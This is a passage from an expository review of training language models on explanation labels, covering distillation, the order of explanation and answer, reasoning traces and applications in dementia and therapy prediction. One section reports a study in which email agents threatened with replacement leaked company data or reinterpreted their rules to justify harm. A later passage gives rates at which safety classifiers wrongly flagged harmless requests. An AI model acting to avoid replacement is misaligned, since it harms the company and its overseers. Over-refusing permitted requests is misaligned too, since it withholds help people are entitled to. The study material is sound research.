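A given wrong rule survives one training example with probability at most $e^{-I}$, and $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-mI}$. With $N$ candidate rules, the chance that any wrong one survives is at most $N e^{-mI}$. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{\ln N + \ln (1/\delta)}{I}$$

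For example, suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, and both ε and δ are 0.05. With answers alone, a wrong rule can match the truth on up to 95% of inputs, so $I$ is about 0.051 and the formula gives 194 examples. If no wrong rule matches both the answer and the steps on more than half of the inputs, $I$ is 0.69 and 15 examples are enough.

At the extremes, steps unrelated to how the answer arises do not change $I$, and an explanation that states the whole rule makes one example sufficient. The theory assumes that test inputs resemble training inputs, so it does not cover Hase and Bansal's correlated rows, but the same reasoning applies. No number of training examples can rule out a wrong rule that matches both the answer and the explanation in all of them.

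*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) finds that, in many cases, a model that learns from answers alone needs more examples as the number of reasoning steps increases. When the steps are also given as labels, the paper's upper limits on the number of examples needed do not depend on the number of steps.

In this theory, explanations never increase the number of examples needed if some candidate rule fits both the answers and the steps perfectly. Otherwise, they can make learning worse. Altabaa and colleagues describe a model that could learn the answers perfectly but can't reproduce any of the steps correctly. If training counts an example as wrong whenever either part is wrong, every rule scores equally badly, and the learner would do better to ignore the steps. A small model trained on long, varied human explanations may face a milder version of this problem.

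The formula also assumes that the learner can search all the candidate rules, so it doesn't cover cases where the data determine the rule but a network fails to find it. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), image models trained on labels alone had more than enough examples of simple geometric shapes to learn the rule behind them, but they missed it and often learned wrong rules that generalised poorly. Like the agents that ignored shape and texture, such models can benefit from an explanation even when the labels are sufficient in principle.

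### Larger models and less perfect explanations

The explanations in these experiments were unusually good, since a program wrote them in consistent wording. The models were small by current standards and had to learn during training what the explanations meant. The agents started with no knowledge of language. Hase and Bansal expected that as language models improved, they would need fewer explanations because they would have more knowledge, but would also become better at interpreting the explanations they received.

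Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found an effect in language models much like the one with colour and shape. They wrote two documents that justified the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, one by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on texts discussing the first document and another copy on texts discussing the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

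Here the models read the reasons in separate texts before they saw the examples, so the reasons were not explanation labels for individual answers. The texts also promoted the values directly. But models that read the texts without the cheese training generalised less well, so the result depended on both the reasons and the examples.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a safety problem in which a model working as a company's email agent encounters information that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Training on texts about the intended values and then on ordinary conversations cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. With training on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the texts, the rates were 48% and 14%, respectively.

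The advantage shrank as the number of conversations grew towards 80,000. At 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about as well when trained only on conversations with reasoning, as one would expect if the texts mainly resolve ambiguities that a small set of examples leaves. But both versions showed almost no harmful behaviour by then, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

They also compared giving reasons with giving more rules. Starting from five rules, they added either the reasons behind them or more detailed sub-rules of similar length. Both reduced harmful behaviour, but the reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, this reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with sub-rules. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with sub-rules.

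## Explanations written by large models to train small ones

Outside constructed tasks, developers can have a large language model write the explanations and then train a smaller model on them. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The usual motive is cost, since a model with 175 billion parameters needs at least 350 gigabytes of memory on specialised hardware. In standard distillation, the student trains only on the teacher's answers, which serve as end-task labels. If the teacher also writes explanations, developers get explanation labels without hiring annotators.

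### Distilling Step-by-Step

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, as the teacher. Their students were T5 models with between 220 million and 11 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write about ten worked examples for a task, each with an input, an explanation and an answer, and put them in PaLM's prompt.
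2. PaLM follows the same pattern for every training input, writing an explanation and then an answer.
3. T5 trains on every input in two forms. One form begins with the word "label" in square brackets, and its target is the answer. The other begins with "rationale" in square brackets, and its target is PaLM's explanation.

In one maths problem, Jesse has 16 square feet of carpet and needs enough to cover a room that is 11 feet by 15 feet. The explanation is that area equals length times width, so the room's area is 11 × 15 square feet and Jesse needs (11 × 15) − 16 square feet more. A student model trained only on the answers might need many such problems to learn to multiply the sides of a room.

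Let $x_i$ be an input, $y_i$ its label and $r_i$ the explanation, and let $\ell$ be the usual loss on each successive word. Training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, \ell(f(\text{label}, x_i),\, y_i) + \lambda\, \ell(f(\text{rationale}, x_i),\, r_i) \,\big]$$

This is the combined loss again, with one network $f$ doing both tasks. After training, developers need only the "label" prefix, and the student outputs an answer without generating an explanation first. The explanations slightly increase the compute needed for training but not the compute needed to run the student. Hsieh and colleagues did not give the student explanations as inputs, because PaLM would then have to write one for every new question.

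With the other prefix, the student can still write an explanation, but in a separate run, without seeing its own answer. T5 models that explained this way had the worst simulatability scores in the comparison by Hase and colleagues. Hsieh and colleagues evaluated only the student's answers. PaLM also wrote its explanations without seeing the human labels, so when PaLM's answer was wrong, T5 could be training on the correct label and on an argument for a different one.

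The table gives the accuracy of the smallest student and the share of the training data it needed to outperform a model trained on all the labels without explanations. ANLI is a harder inference dataset than e-SNLI, and SVAMP consists of short maths problems.

| Dataset | Training examples | Labels only | Labels and explanations | Data needed to overtake labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 88.38% | 89.51% | 12.5% |
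| ANLI | 16,946 | 43.58% | 49.58% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 8,766 | 62.19% | 63.29% | 75% |
| SVAMP | 720 | 62.63% | 65.50% | 80% |

The data saving on e-SNLI overstates the improvement. The student scored above 88.38% with an eighth of the data and 89.51% with all of it, so the other seven-eighths added about a point at most. When a learning curve is that flat, even a small gain in accuracy looks like a large saving in data. The gain on ANLI is the most convincing, at six points on 1,000 test questions. On SVAMP, the gain amounts to about six of the 200 test problems.

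Better teacher models helped the student more. When GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, wrote the explanations, the student reached 48.15% on ANLI but only 63.00% on SVAMP, where training on labels alone did almost as well.

Students could also outperform the teacher. A T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained on labels and explanations, beat PaLM on ANLI using 80% of the dataset, while the same model trained only on labels struggled to match PaLM even with the full dataset. However, PaLM was given only a handful of examples in its prompt, while T5 was trained on thousands. In a stricter test, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the human labels with PaLM's answers, and the largest T5 model still beat PaLM on three of the four datasets.

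### Before or after the answer

Hsieh and colleagues also trained students to copy PaLM's whole output in its original order, with the explanation before the answer. These students did worse than those trained with the two prefixes on all four datasets. On ANLI and CommonsenseQA they scored 43.50% and 61.37%, slightly worse than students trained without explanations.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, looked into why. They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, each question with its correct answer and asked why that answer was right. They then trained three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and elementary science. The training target was the answer alone, the explanation followed by the answer, or the answer followed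 by the explanation.

| Dataset | Student | No explanation | Explanation before answer | Explanation after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.11 | 67.20 | 70.92 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 67.77 | 70.83 | 72.56 |
| | Gemma-2B | 68.53 | 70.61 | 72.64 |
| OpenbookQA | GPT-2 | 60.20 | 69.71 | 70.26 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 56.81 | 63.49 | 72.49 |
| | Gemma-2B | 58.15 | 65.85 | 68.93 |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.05 | 66.27 | 71.04 |
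| | Phi-1.5 | 76.82 | 79.99 | 81.36 |
| | Gemma-2B | 73.39 | 74.90 | 78.16 |

Explanations helped in both positions, and they helped more after the answer in all nine comparisons. (A clinical study from 2026, covered in the next section, also compares the two orders.) It may seem odd that text after the answer can improve the answer, since developers can stop the student before it starts explaining. The benefit has to come from training, which adjusts the same weights for both parts of the output. With the explanation second, training maximises

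$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(r \mid x, y)$$

and with the explanation first, it maximises

$$\log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

The first objective includes $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of answering correctly from the question alone, which is what the student has to do in use. Under the second, the student is always given the teacher's explanation when it is trained to answer, but in use it has to rely on its own, which may be wrong.

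Label leakage is also a problem under the second objective. Every sample explanation in the teacher's prompts opens with words like "The answer is B because", so a student that copies this style gives its answer in the first few words. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether small models benefit from reasoning before they answer.

Wadhwa and colleagues also examined GPT-2's internal layers, using a tool that estimates which word the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. For 80% of the questions that all three versions of the model got right, the version trained with explanations after the answer gave the correct label a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards. The version trained with explanations before the answer reached this point at about layer 39, and the version trained without explanations at layer 44. The explanations apparently made it easier for the network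 to get from the question to the answer.

### Shuffled words, key words and filler

Students can learn to reason only from explanations that make sense. To test whether students were learning this way, Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of each explanation. For example, one QuaRel question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. The explanation, that bodybuilders typically have more strength, was shuffled into text that starts "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater".

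When explanations came after the answer, shuffled ones worked almost as well as intact ones. GPT-2 scored 69.56 on CommonsenseQA with shuffled explanations and 70.92 with intact ones, and no student lost more than three points from shuffling on any dataset. In all nine cases, a shuffled explanation after the answer gave higher accuracy than an intact explanation before it.

Shuffling explanations that came before the answer sharply reduced accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 fell from 67.20% to 34.56%, and Phi-1.5 fell to 19.37%, about what guessing among five choices would give. On QuaRel, which has two choices, all three students scored below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because they often failed to produce a valid answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this failure in a related test, where students trained to write explanations with masked words before the answer often produced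 mask symbols until they reached the length limit. The drop in accuracy may therefore reflect students getting stuck in gibberish more than a loss of reasoning.

Masking up to about 20% of the words in an explanation made little difference to the students, whether the explanation came before or after the answer. With 60% masked, explanations before the answer were worse than none. Explanations after the answer still helped at 60%, but not beyond it.

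Wadhwa and colleagues next tested whether a few well-chosen words from each explanation would be enough. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each word influenced the answer of a GPT-2 model trained to explain before answering. The explanations averaged about 36 tokens, and they kept the 15 most influential words. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". The table shows GPT-2's accuracy with different text after the answer.

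| Text after the answer in training | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.11 | 60.20 | 59.05 |
| Full explanation | 70.92 | 70.26 | 71.04 |
| Full explanation, shuffled | 69.56 | 70.15 | 70.56 |
| 15 key words | 71.30 | 74.86 | 71.26 |
| 15 key words, shuffled | 71.24 | 74.99 | 71.47 |
| Key words chosen by people | – | – | 67.06 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | 63.81 | 60.02 | 59.90 |

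The key words did at least as well as the full explanations, even in random order. The words that people picked from the explanations helped less. The annotators had to choose a minimal set of up to 15 words, and they missed about 40% of the words that the gradient method selected. Carton and colleagues had likewise found that missing words harm highlights more than extra words do.

The last row shows that extra words don't help merely because they are related to the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues used the 15 words closest in meaning to each answer, according to a standard table of word similarities, and found almost no benefit. The useful words apparently have to connect the answer to the particular question.

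Explanations might also help simply because the extra text gives a model more steps of computation before it answers. One experiment tested this by putting meaningless filler tokens before the answer instead of an explanation. Filler raised GPT-2's accuracy, but the gains levelled off at about 11 tokens and later shrank, and GPT-2 never did as well as with real explanations.

The controls suggest that these students learn which ideas link a question to its answer, such as strength for a question about throwing, but not how to argue from one to the other. Explanations placed after the answer work like a richer label. Similarly, the agents of Lampinen and colleagues learned to notice shape and texture by predicting words that describe them. A student trained on explanations with shuffled words gets nearly the whole benefit, even though anything it writes after its answer is unreadable.

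The evidence has gaps. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test explanations borrowed from other questions. They also did not test words taken only from the question itself, even though many of the key words in the baseball example come from the question. They used short multiple-choice questions and one fairly small teacher, and they say they have not fully worked out the mechanism.

### Random regions in image question answering

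An earlier, similar control on images gave a more extreme result. In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. Models often ignore the picture and give the most common answer for that type of question. Two methods, HINT and SCR, are designed to prevent this by using image regions that people consider relevant, which are the visual equivalent of highlights. HINT penalises the model if its answers are not most sensitive to the regions that people rank highest. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. As with the contrast requirement for film reviews, neither method trains the model to output an explanation.

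Both methods had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test. For example, "two" may be the usual answer to counting questions in training but rare in the test. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In one version they reversed the human scores, so the least relevant regions counted as the most important. In two others they assigned importance at random, either once or afresh on every pass through the data.

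| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Chosen by people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the last four rows were not significant. The models trained on human regions were also right and wrong on nearly the same questions as the others, with about 90% overlap.

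Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the model fit its training data less closely. The model then retains less information about which answers are common, which helps on a test where the common answers differ from those in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. On VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same, the methods lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to about 61%, even with human regions. Finally, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

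The human regions did have some effect on what the models used. With them, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant 30% of the time for HINT and 20% for SCR, both higher than with the wrong regions. But the accuracy gain didn't depend on this.

The content of the explanations evidently mattered more for Wadhwa and colleagues' student models, which gained almost nothing from words that were merely similar to the answer. Both papers show that researchers can't tell whether a model has learned from the reasons just by comparing it with one trained on labels without explanations. They also need a control that keeps the extra training signal but removes its meaning.

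### Explanations and reasoning traces

Many language models now write long reasoning traces before they answer, and developers train smaller models on these too. A trace can look just like an explanation, but the model uses it to compute the answer, whereas an explanation justifies an answer that the writer already has. A student model can learn from explanations and then answer without writing one. A student trained on traces has to write a trace first because it needs the intermediate results. In the carpet problem, writing down that 11 × 15 is 165 makes it easier to reach 149.

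This difference may explain when text before the answer helps. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 18 tasks, with and without step-by-step text from GPT-3.5 before the answer. The text raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four maths datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, including classifying news and resolving ambiguous pronouns. Replacing the text with blank tokens of the same length removed the harm, so the content of the text had caused it. In a sample of 100 new errors, most came from text that was illogical or missed the point. For example, one trained model wrote that a news item about a Sun Microsystems conference concerned a company's decisions, and classified it as business instead of technology.

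Some training data falls between explanations and reasoning traces, because the teacher writes it knowing the answer but the student learns to write it before answering. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the teacher sees the correct diagnosis and writes text that appears to work towards it, having been told not to name the disease until the end. The student then has to write such a text before giving its own diagnosis. *TraceForge* (2026) similarly keeps a strong teacher's answer and reconstructs reasoning for it in the style of the student's model family. Seeing the answer may not greatly change what a teacher writes. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared explanations written with and without the label and found them similar in meaning, at least where the teacher could find the right label unaided.

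The order of steps matters much more in reasoning traces than in explanations that follow the answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 4,618 long traces, which raised its average score on four maths tests from 56.7 to 66.3. When all the steps in the traces were shuffled, the trained model scored only 56.1. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers still raised the score to 63.1, and training on traces with 70% of their digits replaced at random raised it to 62.0.

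Studies from 2026 support the finding that traces need not be correct to be useful. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models only on traces with wrong final answers, and these models gained 94.7% as much in maths as models trained on correct traces. A wrong answer can come from a single slip in an otherwise sound trace. The useful part of the traces is apparently the record of trying things out. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the same problems and worked solutions, with or without the exploratory reasoning before them. On a competition maths test, the model scored 66.0% with the reasoning and 17.0% without it, compared with 14.7% before training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing, and training on the reasoning also made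 models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or mainly changes how models use existing ones, according to a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*.

Traces can also be useful for training without being valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial maths problems for which a program can check every step. A model trained on lightly shuffled traces got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, about the same as with clean traces (58.0%), though none of the traces it wrote passed the check. Heavier shuffling cut accuracy to 27.8%. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still correctly answered 82% of questions like those in training, mostly the short ones, but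 on longer problems they did little better than a program that always answers zero. Even the model trained on clean traces became less reliable as problems got harder. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace, and more than half of those traces had no errors in form or arithmetic that would alert a reader.

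## Generated explanations in disease prediction

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a common assumption in medical AI, that a model predicts better if it also learns to explain. Their task was to predict from a health record whether a person will have dementia in five years. An explanation for this prediction can only point to things that make one outcome more likely, whereas writing out the steps of a carpet problem helps a model because the answer follows from them.

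Su and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, on 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 later developed Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. Each record lists diagnoses, cognitive test results and lifestyle factors, with the person's age at each. The average person has 17.7 of the 1,167 possible entries. The researchers deleted all entries from the year before a dementia diagnosis. They also matched people with and without dementia by sex and by the age at which their records stop, so that a model could not use record length to distinguish them.

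GPT-5.2 wrote each explanation from a record and its correct label. It had to justify the label in six to eight sentences, using only evidence in the record and without stating the label. One man had epilepsy at 62, a depressive episode at 69, poor cognitive test results at 70 and cerebrovascular disease at 73, and then developed dementia. GPT-5.2 wrote that his test results and cerebrovascular disease made a diagnosis within five years plausible. For people who did not develop dementia, it had to explain why the record lacked strong warning signs. It also wrote explanations in a second format with three fixed steps: picking out the relevant events, weighing them and drawing a conclusion consistent with the label.

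### Labels alone against explanations first

Su and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to output either the label alone or one of the two kinds of explanation followed by the label. They trained each model on every combination of these three formats, three training set sizes and four learning rates, producing 72 trained models. They then tested each trained model on the same 853 people with seven ways of choosing its output words, for a total of 504 configurations.

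Their main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who developed dementia than to a randomly chosen person who did not (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The risk score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to 1 and 0 when it writes the label.

| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best configuration | Gain from ten times the data |
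|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.065 |
| Free explanation, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 | 0.030 |
| Three steps, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 | 0.005 |

The best explanation-first configuration did worse than the median label-only one (0.755). Qwen3-8B, which its developers built with more emphasis on reasoning, did not close the gap. It scored higher than Qwen2.5 with labels alone (0.750 against 0.719) but lower with free explanations (0.587 against 0.620). The size of the gap is more persuasive than the p-values Su and colleagues report, which are as small as 10⁻⁵⁷. Those p-values treat the configurations as independent evidence, but many configurations share a trained model and all share the same test subjects.

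The best explanation-first model also made more errors than the best label-only model. It raised 86 false alarms, compared with 26, and missed 112 people who developed dementia, compared with 98. Many of the false alarms were people with a high body mass index, a history of smoking or slightly weak test results, which are real risk factors but are also common among people who stay well. In some of the missed cases, the model dismissed several risk factors because the record contained no dementia code. The data stop before the first of the codes that define the label, so these codes are missing from everyone's record and their absence can't help predict who will get dementia.

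### The same text after the label

Su and colleagues then trained models on the same free explanations with the label moved to the front.

| Model | Label only | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Putting the label first removed the harm for both models. It had the same effect on the small student models that Wadhwa and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions.

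Whether label-first training beats label-only training is less clear. Going by the error counts, only about 190 of the 853 test subjects developed dementia, so an ROC-AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The label-first models score 0.032 and 0.017 higher, and Su and colleagues report no significance test for either difference. On PR-AUC, which penalises false alarms among the people ranked most at risk, the label-first version of Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower than the label-only one (0.505 against 0.516). Su and colleagues claim only that label-first training matches label-only training.

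The order experiment's results are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment's. Its explanation-first Qwen2.5 model scored 0.738, higher than any of the 168 free-explanation configurations in the grid. Something in the set-up must have differed, but Su and colleagues don't give the settings. Putting explanations first also lowered this model's score by only 0.044, compared with 0.099 in the grid.

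### Were the explanations bad?

The simplest alternative account is that GPT-5.2 wrote poor explanations. A clinical expert scored a sample of them for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record, and the averages ranged from 7.00 to 8.67, apparently out of 10. These scores are reassuring, but they are one person's opinion of a sample whose size the paper doesn't give. The sample was probably small, because all four averages for women are whole numbers. The expert was also judging whether the explanations were medically sound, and a sound explanation can still mention mostly things that people without dementia have too.

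The second check put explanations in the prompt instead of the training data. Without any training, the two models had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.563 when asked to reason before giving a risk. Adding five worked examples, each with a record, an explanation and a risk, raised this to 0.648. Su and colleagues conclude that the explanations carry useful information. But they did not test the same five examples without the explanations, so the records and risks alone may explain the improvement. GPT-5.4 wrote these examples in the same style as the texts that had failed in training, but they are not the same texts.

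Su and colleagues repeated the main comparison on cardiovascular disease, with Qwen3-8B and 1,533 training records. ROC-AUC was 0.669 with labels alone and 0.632 with explanations first. Labels alone again scored higher, but with only one training run for each method, a gap this size could easily be chance. They did not test the label-first order on this disease.

### Explaining before knowing

Su and colleagues' own account starts from the fact that GPT-5.2 was given the outcome when it wrote the explanations, and selected evidence that fitted it. An explanation-first model has to write the same kind of text without being given the outcome. It learns to rely on explanations because those in its training data always supported the right answer, but in use it has only its own explanation, which may support the wrong one. A label-first model predicts from the record and then explains an answer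 it already has, as GPT-5.2 did.

A little probability makes the problem more precise. Let $x$ be the record, $y$ the label and $r$ the explanation, and let $q(r \mid x, y)$ describe how GPT-5.2 writes explanations once it knows the label. A model that sees only the record can at best learn the mixture

$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, q(r \mid x, y)$$

If 30% of people with a certain record develop dementia, a model that perfectly imitates its training explanations will generate explanations for dementia 30% of the time and against it 70% of the time. Each explanation in effect samples one of the possible outcomes at random, and the label that follows mostly repeats that outcome.

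Sampling an explanation before predicting can lower ROC-AUC even if the model's underlying risk estimates are unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 people have a 10% risk and 200 have a 60% risk. A model that outputs these risks has an ROC-AUC of 0.75. If it instead samples an explanation for or against disease according to each person's risk, then gives the answer that explanation supports, its ROC-AUC is 0.625. Always choosing the most probable words would remove the randomness, but it would still turn a graded risk into something close to a yes or no. Su and colleagues took the risk score after the explanation, so this may account for some of the gap they measured. They don't report averaging each person's score over many sampled explanations, which would show how much.

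*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also treats reasoning written backwards from an answer as a mismatch between training and use. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint by Lee and colleagues in which training on such reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points on the hardest problems.

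Su and colleagues never trained on explanations written without the label, though, so their experiments can't establish that knowing the label was the cause. An explanation-first model has to rely on its own explanation in either case, and that alone could worsen its predictions. Hsieh and colleagues' student models also did worse when the explanation came before the answer, although PaLM had written those explanations without seeing the human labels.

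The order experiment is better at ruling out causes. The label-first models learned the same text in the same proportions, and their predictions got no worse. The label's small share of that text, less than 2%, therefore can't be enough to cause the harm, though Su and colleagues also suggest it as a cause. Nor can it be enough that learning to write plausible medical stories teaches a model to look at the wrong risk factors. At most, it does so when the model has to base its prediction on the story.

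### Gains on therapy transcripts

Other applied studies from 2026 report that explanations improved predictions. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use transcripts of text-based counselling sessions in Chinese to predict how clients rated their relationship with the counsellor. After each of 793 sessions, the client answered 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, covering agreement on goals, agreement on how to reach them ("tasks") and the emotional bond. GPT-4o drafted an explanation for each of the 9,516 ratings, and one of two licensed counselling experts checked and revised it.

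The researchers trained two models with and without these explanations. They divided the clients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the others. The table gives the average correlation with the clients' real ratings.

| Part of the relationship | Llama 3.1-8B, ratings only | Llama 3.1-8B, with explanations | Qwen2.5-7B, ratings only | Qwen2.5-7B, with explanations |
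|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Tasks | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Bond | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

For comparison, the counsellors' own ratings had correlations of 0.22 to 0.30 with their clients' ratings. The explanations improved the results in every row, but the gains are modest compared with the variation between groups of clients (standard deviation 0.05 to 0.13).

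Knowledge of the label can't explain the difference from the dementia results, because GPT-4o also had the clients' ratings before it wrote the explanations. The order of the output might explain it. The prompt puts the rating on one line and the reason on the next, so CARE is a label-first model, and label-first training did no harm in the dementia study either.

The explanations also had different authors. Experts may have removed mistakes that a language model would leave in, but nobody trained a model on GPT-4o's unrevised drafts, so the benefit of the experts' revisions is unknown.

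The tasks also differ. A client rates the same conversation that the model reads, and the conversation often contains the reason for the rating. For example, when one client gave a low rating for having a clearer idea of what to change, the explanation could quote the client's complaint about still not knowing what to do. A health record contains no such direct evidence about the patient's next five years. CARE was also trained on only about 630 sessions in each run, and explanations have tended to help most when labels are scarce. The order seems the most likely reason for the different results because Su and colleagues changed it while keeping the text the same, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

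CARE's explanations can be convincing and wrong. In one session, the client turned up ten minutes late after falling asleep and later stopped replying. The client rated the bond 1.25 out of 5, but CARE predicted 4.25 and cited the words "Sorry" and "Thanks" as signs of mutual respect. Experts gave CARE's explanations between 4.77 and 4.87 out of 5 for "faithfulness", but they were scoring agreement with the conversation and the rating, not whether CARE had used the evidence it cited.

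### Other orders and other authors

Alderete and colleagues tested whether the content of an explanation matters when the explanation follows the label. They trained a model with 400 million parameters to classify requests to chatbots as safe or unsafe, using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Writing a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, while a sentence of the same length with no content did not help. The dementia and therapy studies lack this kind of control. The benefit may be limited, since all the models they trained, with or without reasons, wrongly flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless requests that looked harmful. A model with 8 billion parameters that they had not trained flagged 2–3%.

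Explaining before answering does not always harm a model's predictions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a model to predict whether Chinese workers without a regular employer would join a pension scheme, and which one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted each worker's choice and explained it without seeing the answer. Its prediction was right in 88.9% of cases, and the researchers kept those explanations. For the rest, they gave Claude the answer and had it rewrite the explanation. The trained model, which explains before it answers, scored 0.932 on a combined F1 measure. A model trained without the rewritten explanations scored 0.935, and the difference was not significant.

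That is what we would expect from Su and colleagues' account, since most of these explanations came from a model that did not know the answer. But the task was also much easier. Workers who had paid into a scheme for years usually kept paying, so an explanation written before the answer would rarely support the wrong answer.

For *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) used a pipeline of language models to extract 32,557 technical problems from research papers, each with its solution and the scientists' justification for it. They then trained two models to propose solutions, with or without writing a justification first, and GPT-5 graded the proposals for 156 new problems. With justifications, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 3.09 to 3.80 out of 10 for novelty and from 3.22 to 4.05 for technical detail. The second model, a version of Qwen distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did not improve significantly.

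These scientists already knew their solutions when they wrote their justifications, and the justifications came before the solutions in training, yet this did no harm. One possible reason is that the training had a second stage that rewarded the models for writing good justifications and solutions of their own. This gave them practice at working from their own explanations, which the dementia models never had. But Qwen3-32B improved only relative to training on solutions alone. Before any training, it scored 4.21 for novelty and 4.53 for technical detail, so the justifications mainly limited the damage from training.

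Developers may still want explanations in the training data when they don't improve predictions, because a model trained on labels alone can lose the ability to explain its predictions. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, researchers asked label-only models to give reasons before judging whether an image was persuasive. The model based on Qwen failed to do so 13.4% of the time, and the one based on LLaVA failed 86.4% of the time. *TLRD* (2026) reports the same problem with predictions from tables of data. When its label-only models did give explanations, the explanations were shallow and the predictions got much worse. One version of Google's Gemma 3 did worse on a set of dating profiles than it had before being trained on labels.

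## Explanation labels computed from the model itself

An explanation label can record what affected the model's own output, whereas most of the labels so far give a reason why an answer is right. Researchers change something, such as a word in the input, run the model again and note whether its answer changes. They then train the model to report the result. SelfCite and CREDIT used such measurements to improve citations.

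These labels can explain a model's mistakes. If a model wrongly calls the kettle review positive because of the word "lovely", removing that word should change its answer, and researchers can then use "lovely" as the label. The labels can also be cheap because nobody has to write them. But each set describes only the model it was computed from, and any faults in the measurement carry over into the labels.

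### Removing one word at a time

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used one of the simplest measurements. Their models were two sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting news headlines by topic, and SNLI, the inference dataset behind e-SNLI. If the model's answer to input $x$ is $\hat{y}$, the influence of a word $w$ is

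$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

where $x_{-w}$ is the input with $w$ replaced by the word "REDACTED" in square brackets. This is the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight. The word with the most influence becomes the training explanation.

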